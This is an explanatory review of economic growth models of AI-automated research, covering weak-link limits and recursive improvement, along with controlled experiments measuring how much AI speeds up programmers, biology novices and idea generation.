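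In the first case, machines take over some research tasks and then automation stops. If a project has ten equally demanding tasks, all of them essential, and machines do five, the researchers can move to the remaining five, with twice as many people on each. Research output doubles and stays doubled, but the number of researchers soon limits it again. As long as ideas get harder to find, the economy ends up with better technology and the same long-run growth rate as before.

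Growth can stay permanently higher if automation continues. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining research tasks every year. The same number of people then work on fewer tasks each year, so effective research effort grows by about 5% a year even if nobody joins the workforce. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this supports technological growth of about 1.7% a year. Automation could thus replace the population growth that Charles Jones's earlier model relied on, although technological growth would not accelerate.

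Aghion and colleagues found much larger effects from complete automation, and the result depended on what the machines took over.

If machines do all the work of producing goods, output equals A · K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital. Machines can then build more machines without needing more workers. Output grows at the rate g + s · A − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year, 20% of output is invested, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine at first produces a quarter of its own value in a year, the economy grows by 2%. Technology doubles after about 35 years, and growth rises to 7%. After another 35 years it reaches 17%. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call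 this a Type I explosion.

If machines do all the research, output can become infinite in finite time, which is called a Type II explosion. The equation for new ideas is then dA/dt = K · A^(1−β). People still produce the goods, and the economy invests part of its output in research machines. An explosion follows if β is below one, which is the same as r being above one because λ is one in this equation. The software example has the same threshold, but here the extra researchers come from investment.

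Aghion and colleagues also wrote down a version of Good's argument, in which AI works directly on its own intelligence, A, and dA/dt = A^(1+ω). Intelligence becomes infinite in finite time if ω is above zero. In the software example, ω is λ − β, so Good in effect assumed that this difference was positive. Even if intelligence grew this way, they expected modest direct effects on the production of goods, because production also needs physical work. Output would follow intelligence upward only if the superintelligent system could also invent much better ways of doing that work.

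### Why machines and researchers behave differently

A human research workforce does not grow in proportion to output, and this breaks the feedback loop from ideas to income to more ideas. If better technology doubles a country's income, the country can pay its scientists more or hire some people away from other jobs, but it will not have twice as many people.

If machines can do research, higher income can lead to more research. When income doubles and the country invests the same share of it, the stock of machines eventually doubles too. The country then has twice the research effort, which leads to more ideas and more income. In their review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe this as letting capital "self-replicate".

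The effect is stronger because ideas can be reused, as Paul Romer pointed out. A country with twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much using the ideas it already has, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output. Slow population growth limits this advantage when people are essential, but if machines can replace them, every input that matters can grow with output.

Complete automation may not be necessary. Aghion and colleagues worked out a case in which machines can replace people to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines do and q the share of research tasks. If a 1% rise in A raises output by 1%, their condition for infinite output in finite time becomes:

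r · q / (1 − p) > 1

The term q reduces the effect of research because machines do only part of it. Dividing by 1 − p adds the effect of investment. When output rises by 1%, the stock of machines eventually rises by 1% too. This raises output by a further p%, which pays for more machines, and so on. Including the initial 1%, output rises by a total of 1/(1 − p)%.

If machines do all the research and none of the production, the condition is again r > 1. The condition is the same if they do half of each, because the two effects cancel out. For the American economy, the record of human research suggests an r of about 0.2 to 0.5, so machines would have to do between two-thirds and five-sixths of the tasks in both production and research. This result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution, since with an elasticity below one, machines would have to do every task.

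Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of this condition and supplied a correct one, so the condition still holds. Charles Jones has since posted an annotated copy of the chapter that links to another correct proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### Several weak loops together

AI companies depend on chips as well as software. Better AI could help engineers design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It distinguishes this technological feedback between sectors from economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing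 difficulty of finding ideas.

Their model allows for many sectors, but a small example with software, hardware and an economy that buys chips shows the logic. The work that AI researchers can do depends on their effective computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. In this example, growth accelerates if:

f_s · r_s + f_h · r_h + p > 1

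Here f_s and f_h are the shares of software and hardware research that machines do, and r_s and r_h are the returns to research in each field. The last term, p, is the percentage by which output rises when effective computing power rises by 1%. The example assumes that spending on chips rises in step with output. The returns r_s and r_h already include diminishing returns, so the sum only has to exceed one.

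Suppose p is 0.1 and machines do all software research, where r is 0.7, and 5% of hardware research, where the history of chip density implies an r of about 5. If effective computing power rises by 10%, the added research eventually improves software by 7% and hardware by 2.5%, and the larger economy buys 1% more chips. Computing power therefore rises by roughly another 10.5%, slightly more than the initial 10%, so growth speeds up. Without the economic feedback, the second increase would be only 9.5%, and growth would slow down.

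A test of software alone is therefore incomplete. Evidence that r for software is below one would rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but not one in which hardware and investment also respond. The loops differ greatly in speed. A company can install better software within days, while a new chip design needs testing and a new factory takes years to build. These delays do not change whether the sum exceeds one, but they could postpone the acceleration for a long time.

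Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure is much less secure than the general condition, because it depends on the starting growth rates and on the returns to research in every sector. The six years also begin when AI has fully automated software research, not from today.

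### A century of progress in a decade

A large acceleration does not require AI progress to sustain itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how much research effort is needed to fit a century of technological progress, at the recent pace, into ten years. They used the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, based on Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. With the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, these values give technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires growth ten times as fast, or 12.5% a year.

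The estimate of the extra effort has two parts. First, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so raising the rate of progress tenfold takes about 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)). Second, ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year, rather than the usual 4%, to maintain that rate. Over ten years, this multiplies effort by about another 29, for a total increase of roughly 620 times. If effort rises smoothly without the initial jump, it has to double about every year.

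MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimated how much AI research effort might grow in the decade after it matches the total research effort of people. At the rates they observed, AI systems were becoming about ten times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of AI research effort by 25 a year. Their conservative scenario assumes much less:

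- Training runs stop growing because of limits on electric power.
- Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year.
- Computing power for running the systems doubles each year.
- AI progress does not sustain its own acceleration.

Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculated that technology would end up around 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. (Solving the equation directly gives slightly under 300 years, which makes no difference to the argument.)

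The r in this calculation is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31, far below the dividing line. Progress speeds up anyway because research effort grows so quickly, as people keep building data centres and the algorithms keep improving at a rate the scenario takes as given. If those outside sources of growth stopped, technological progress would slow down again.

This makes the calculation easier to accept than one that ends in infinity, but some of its other assumptions are doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse count an AI researcher as equivalent to a human one, although much research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical experiments. They acknowledge that some work, such as a clinical trial, takes time however many researchers are available. They reply that progress could still be very fast on average if fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced quickly. They add that AI systems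 could design much better experiments and reuse old data, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and robots. The first reply is the weakest, since faster progress in mathematics may not make up for slow progress in medicine. The argument about better experiments is stronger, but nobody knows to what extent better design can replace additional experiments.

Trammell raised a more basic objection. With λ = 0.75, every tenfold increase in researchers makes progress about 5.6 times as fast, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from a billion to ten billion, but the historical data contain nothing like a ten-million-fold increase. If large research efforts eventually run out of work that they can do in parallel, a logarithm might describe them better, with each tenfold increase adding the same amount to the growth rate. When MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a logarithm, a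 ten-million-fold increase raised annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, more than ten times as fast. This calculation left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they conceded that with it included, a century of progress in a decade no longer seems a clear result.

### What the models can establish

In these models, whether growth accelerates depends on quantities such as the returns to research, the share of tasks that machines can do and the response of investment. Economists have to estimate these quantities from data.

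The equations also hold r constant, but it is unlikely to stay constant for long. In the example with r = 1.5, efficiency improves a thousandfold in about five years only if returns stay that high through all ten doublings. Returns must eventually fall as software approaches the best that is physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but think current systems are very far from the limit, partly because a language model uses roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. A distant limit leaves room for a long acceleration, but r could fall below one well before software reaches that limit.

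Most of these models also leave out firms' choices about what to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that can combine closely related ideas, which is easier, or distant ones, which is riskier but leads to bigger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, so at first companies attempt more of them. But AI also helps their competitors, and a company that expects a rival to replace its product sooner has less to gain from a big advance. Under some conditions, automating research beyond a certain point therefore shifts companies toward smaller improvements. In the paper's simulation, knowledge could grow more slowly if this shift was strong enough. The result is theoretical, like the explosions, but it means that more automated research may not produce proportionally more progress, even when the AI researchers are as good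 as people.

Economists can still use such models to compare assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model of the American economy to compare three paths of AI progress through 2030, which it calls modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual economic growth by 2030. Each forecast depends on how capable AI becomes, which the model takes as an input.

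## Growth models in which some tasks still need people

Growth accelerates easily in a model where machines can do every task, or where extra machine work makes up for scarce human work. Many economists doubt that the real economy will meet either condition soon. In their models, people still do some essential tasks for decades, and those tasks limit what the machines can achieve. Aghion and colleagues had already suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". More recent work estimates this limit for the whole economy and for research.

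### One unlimited task

Economists call the essential tasks that hold back output weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine all the tasks in an economy into its total output, Y:

Y = (Σ α_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y_i is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, α_i is the weight of that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A very large Y_i then adds almost nothing to the sum, so total output depends mostly on the scarce tasks.

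Suppose a firm designs, builds and installs kitchens, and the three tasks have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 3 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃). The firm starts with 100 units of each task, so its output is 100. If software then produces unlimited designs for free, the design term drops to zero and output rises to 3 / (1/100 + 1/100), or 150. Better designs help, perhaps because builders make fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to build and install the kitchens. If robots then do unlimited building, output reaches 300, and only installation limits it.

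The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Output with unlimited design | Output with unlimited design and building |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 119 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 338 | 2,700 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The firm can also retrain its designers. If each task started with the same number of workers and the designers split evenly between building and installation, those two tasks rise to 150 units each. With σ at 0.5, output is then 225 instead of 150, so moving the designers multiplies output by 1.5, as the free designs did.

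### What unlimited software would be worth

If nobody changes jobs, making a task unlimited multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the task's initial share of total spending. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford University, Charles Jones (2026) used this 2% gain to show how little a single unlimited task might add. With σ at 0.3, the value that he and Christopher Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

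Jones and Tonetti also considered all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they took to be half of all labour and a third of GDP. If the supply of this work became unlimited, output would rise by a little under 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple if it is 0.75.

These calculations hold everything else fixed, so they are too low as forecasts. They leave out programmers moving to other jobs and people using the free software to invent things. For software alone, the job changes would matter little. But if half of the workforce lost its old tasks and could move into the remaining human work, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%, compared with 19% if nobody moved. A lawyer would need time to become an electrician, so the gain would probably start near 19% and rise as people retrained.

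In an essay also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that computers can invert a matrix (a routine step in statistics) almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Radiologists are his example of weak links within one job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the work they do besides reading scans.

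He warns that weak links could bring the harms of AI sooner than the benefits. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker can do damage by breaking just one. Software that is exceptionally good at programming might add little to GDP and still let a criminal disable part of the financial system.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

No one can observe σ for all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti relied on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review of those studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because a firm facing higher wages can also give machines tasks that people used to do, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

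Spending on computers is a separate clue to the elasticity of substitution. When a product becomes much cheaper, buyers use more of it, but its share of their budget rises only if it readily replaces other things. Information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has become far more plentiful. An elasticity below one would produce this fall.

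The evidence is reasonably good for past technology, but it comes from machines that did a fairly stable set of tasks. If an AI system kept taking on new tasks, its share of income could grow even with a low σ, because each new task would bring its own share of spending.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much American productivity growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over human tasks. They started from the result that automating a task contributes nothing at the moment of the switch. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves no money at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a task costs $50 a day either way and the machine's cost then falls by 4% a year, the task costs the firm about a third less after ten years.

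They therefore divided the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry that existed in 1950, still exist today, and could in principle be done by people. They then asked it what percentage of each task was automated at ten-year intervals and averaged the answers, a measurement they call "heroic". For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81%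 in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

They also assumed that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining one. This follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic and chess tend to be easy for machines and hard for people, while walking is the reverse. Firms would then first automate the tasks that take people the most time.

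With these inputs, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and people's baseline rate of improvement was roughly zero. Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, at about 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but that work would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered.

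If the measurements are right, this strongly supports the idea of weak links, but the result depends heavily on them. The lost share is 57% with σ at 0.1 but 134% with σ at 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, nearly all productivity growth would be attributed to the baseline, and the minimum advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case.

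The January version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) calls the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in its results. In that version, freezing automation removed "essentially all" productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the researchers gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87% comes from the March version, which the researchers still describe as preliminary. ChatGPT can apply the same rules to every industry, as they hoped, but it has few records from which to judge how much of a 1957 factory's management was automated, and it can make the same mistake across industries.

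### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then added an idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, and some of that output funds more research. They ran the model with two sets of numbers.

In the simulation where AI continues past patterns, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had across private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, the average person is 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

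For the other simulation, they assumed that machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where their advantage over people was at least 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060.

The infinite result requires machines to take over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth still speeds up for decades, but it eventually drops to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slow simulation, whether that last 3% can be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years.

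The estimates are still changing. Compared with the March paper, the slides for Jones's May talk show slightly faster growth in the slow simulation and much faster growth in the other, where the rate is 13% instead of just under 10%.

The two futures differ mainly in how fast machines take over tasks. When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if this ratio is above one:

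(0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is total economic growth at the start. With σ at 0.3, an x of 1.7% gives a ratio of almost exactly one, and an x of 4% gives about two. The slow simulation is therefore close to the dividing line. With σ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, its ratio would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode.

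The model also simplifies by treating research as using the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same pace. It therefore cannot represent an AI company that automates most of its own research while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

### The speed limit on research

Research has weak links of its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) describes how economists study the American economy with confidential government data. They have to think of a question, win approval from the Census Bureau, travel to a secure data centre, write and check the analysis, and pass a review before they can publish. To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to find a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, look for a compound that blocks it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already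 help write the code for an analysis and study the protein, but it cannot shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

The limit on a single project is easy to calculate. If a fraction f of its time cannot be shortened and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (f + (1−f)/k)

However large k becomes, the factor stays below 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. To take invented numbers, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including seven for experiments, trials and regulatory approval. If AI does everything else instantly, development still takes seven years, so it is only 1.4 times as fast. The gains from extra speed also shrink quite early. When a quarter of the time is fixed, AI that does the rest ten times as fast makes the project 3.1 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI makes it four times as fast.

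Benjamin Jones asked instead how much more progress a laboratory can make for the same money. The laboratory can put the money it saves by using AI into the remaining tasks, as the kitchen firm did when it retrained its designers. With σ at 0.5, this raises the limit from 1/f to 1/f², where f is now the share of spending that goes to tasks AI cannot improve.

| Share that AI cannot improve | Largest speed-up of one project (share of time) | Largest increase in progress for the same budget (share of spending, σ = 0.5) |
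|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The right-hand column applies when people can buy more of the scarce task, for example by hiring technicians. It does not apply when the scarce task is waiting. A company can run ten trials at once, which may lead to more drugs, but a trial that depends on the results of an earlier one still has to wait for them.

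About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. Benjamin Jones calculated that if all the machines and materials behind that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a microscope or a building, and if only half of that third pays for work that AI could do, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over researchers' own tasks has a much larger effect. In his calculations, infinitely productive machines that also do a quarter of what researchers do now would make progress four times as fast, while machines that do 90% of it would make progress 225 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks. If they took over 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines. Dario Amodei,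 the head of Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this reasoning, the effect of those geniuses would depend mostly on how many different research tasks they can do.

Benjamin Jones took σ = 0.5 from his earlier research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They compared teams whose members had different records of success, to see whether a strong member made up for a weak one. The elasticity was below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. Such direct evidence about research is rare, but it comes from teams of people, and AI systems might combine with people differently.

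He also argues from experience. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced in proportion. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of drug design enormously faster, but not drug design as a whole. Both examples fit a low σ, but they involve tools that do one thing, so they are weak evidence about what happens when AI takes over many steps at once.

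Even a large acceleration in one field may do little for the economy, because national productivity also depends on the fields that advance slowly. But an increase in growth far short of tenfold would still matter. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be almost 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at the current rate.

### Objections to the models

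Coey's (2026) essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint.

The most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti is a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% it cites from their fastest simulation. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical labour around 2030. The blogger also objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can learn many different tasks.

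The point about the data is fair, since a trend that comes from combine harvesters and spot-welding robots may not apply to software that moves from one kind of work to another. The prediction about robots has less support. It relies partly on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, but these mostly concern software. Bayesian Investor claims that the pattern extends to physical work, but cites only a few robotics papers.

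Charles Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient through the night, teaching a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the rest need not slow anything down. This is a good objection to treating every human job as a weak link, since a country could build more chip factories and robots without automating professional sport. The objection works less well for electrical work, because chip factories need electricians.

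The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human labour. That is true only if people and machines can produce more of whatever is still scarce. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the later limits. If σ is low, a shortage of energy holds back output just as a shortage of electricians would.

Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks also concerns pace, and weak-link arithmetic supports it. Suppose machines can supply effectively unlimited output of automated tasks, and workers can always move to the remaining tasks. Each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the others. With σ at 0.3, output per person then rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. If this happened every forty years, as the historical rate of 1.7% a year implies,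 growth would be about 2.5% a year. If it happened every five years, growth would be about 22% a year, because the tasks holding back output would be automated sooner.

Automation can also create human work, because new instruments can give researchers new things to do. Particle physicists have used computers to speed up key parts of their research enormously, but the economist Bronwyn Hall observed in a published discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper that people still do a large share of the important tasks. A fixed list of tasks, like the one Jones and Tonetti gave ChatGPT, leaves out new tasks, so it may make people's share of the work seem to shrink faster than it does.

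### Evidence that could settle the argument

The disagreement about speed will probably be resolved first. At the historical rate of automation, people would still do about 17% of Jones and Tonetti's tasks in 2030, down from 19% in 2023. At the computer industry's rate, they would do about 14%. If Bayesian Investor is right, people would by then do hardly any of the tasks that growth requires. An independent count based on workplace records rather than a chatbot's estimates could distinguish this last outcome from the other two, but it probably couldn't distinguish 17% from 14%.

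Spending patterns could show whether σ is below one. If AI gets much cheaper at a fixed set of research tasks and laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on those tasks, σ is below one, as it seems to have been for computers. A rising share would suggest that AI can make up for scarce human work. The test requires a fixed set of tasks because total spending on AI could also rise if AI did more kinds of work.

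Researchers could also run experiments that give some teams AI for only one stage of a project and other teams AI for several stages, then measure how long the whole project takes. If speeding up one stage, such as analysis, barely changes the completion date, other stages are the bottleneck. For AI research, the measurements would have to include computing power, since researchers who have an idea sooner may still have to wait for chips to test it.

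Benjamin Jones suggests building benchmarks for this purpose. PaperBench, released in 2025, comes close. It tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, and divides the work into 8,316 parts that graders can mark separately. The best system at the time completed 21% of the work. With costs and completion times for each part, researchers could estimate how many tasks AI does more cheaply than people and how much the remaining tasks hold back the whole project. But each project starts with a question that somebody has already chosen and answered, so the benchmark cannot test whether AI can find a question worth researching.

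## Controlled experiments on AI in research work

Controlled experiments are one way to measure the share of research tasks that AI can do, which the growth models take as an input. In some experiments, one group of people gets access to AI and a comparable group does not. In others, an AI system does a researcher's work and experts judge the result. In these experiments, AI has done best on well-defined tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably.

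### Programmers with and without AI

Programming takes up much of the working day in AI research and many other sciences. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks when they had an AI coding assistant. Less experienced developers gained more. But counts of finished tasks, like other measures of coding activity, can overstate the gain.

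In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) fixed the tasks in advance. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI for it. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When allowed AI, programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

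Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI was of little help to programmers who knew their projects so well, and that it performed poorly on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. They thought programmers might still gain a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code. On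 AI-assisted tasks, the programmers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, so a study that measured output in lines could have reported a large gain.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and they all worked in a setting that was hard for AI. METR (2025) considered the programmers' misjudgment a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

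METR regards these figures as unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

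A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for what was missing and estimated a speedup of only 20%, even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Programmers and researchers report much larger gains when asked.

### Why people report larger gains than timed tasks show

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median answer for speed was three times as fast.

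AI can increase a researcher's speed more than the value of their work, because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a week on ordinary work and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website, and if it is worth about as much as four hours of ordinary work, the week was no more valuable than 40 hours of ordinary work. In METR's first trial, programmers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, which prevented most of this effect.

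People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Looking back, the survey respondents put the value of AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The programmers in the first trial had a similar impression at the time. They believed AI cut their task time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times their speed without AI. The two groups were different, so the survey answers for 2026 can't be corrected by the same amount, but the comparison shows that self-reports can agree with one another and still be wrong.

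Differences between the samples probably also contribute to the difference in results. METR's second trial lost people who relied heavily on AI, while METR's survey may have attracted them, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

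Some of the difference is probably real, because the survey asked about newer tools than either trial tested. A typical gain well above zero but below a doubling would fit all this evidence, though none of it measures the gain directly. Surveys that AI companies run among their own staff have most of the same problems.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test for a chatbot, which can explain a procedure but cannot carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to find out whether AI might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading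 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that AI could still have had a large effect in either direction. The data are consistent with AI users being between a quarter and 2.6 times as likely to finish as people without AI.

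Partial progress is more informative. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

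The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The AI group therefore ordered materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work.

Unlike the programmers, AI users in the laboratory became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The difference from the programmers may be that laboratory workers can see when a cell culture has died, but programmers cannot see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

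The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already know which reagents to order and might catch a wrong DNA sequence before losing a week to it.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Other experiments use AI in place of a researcher. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers judged these and an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

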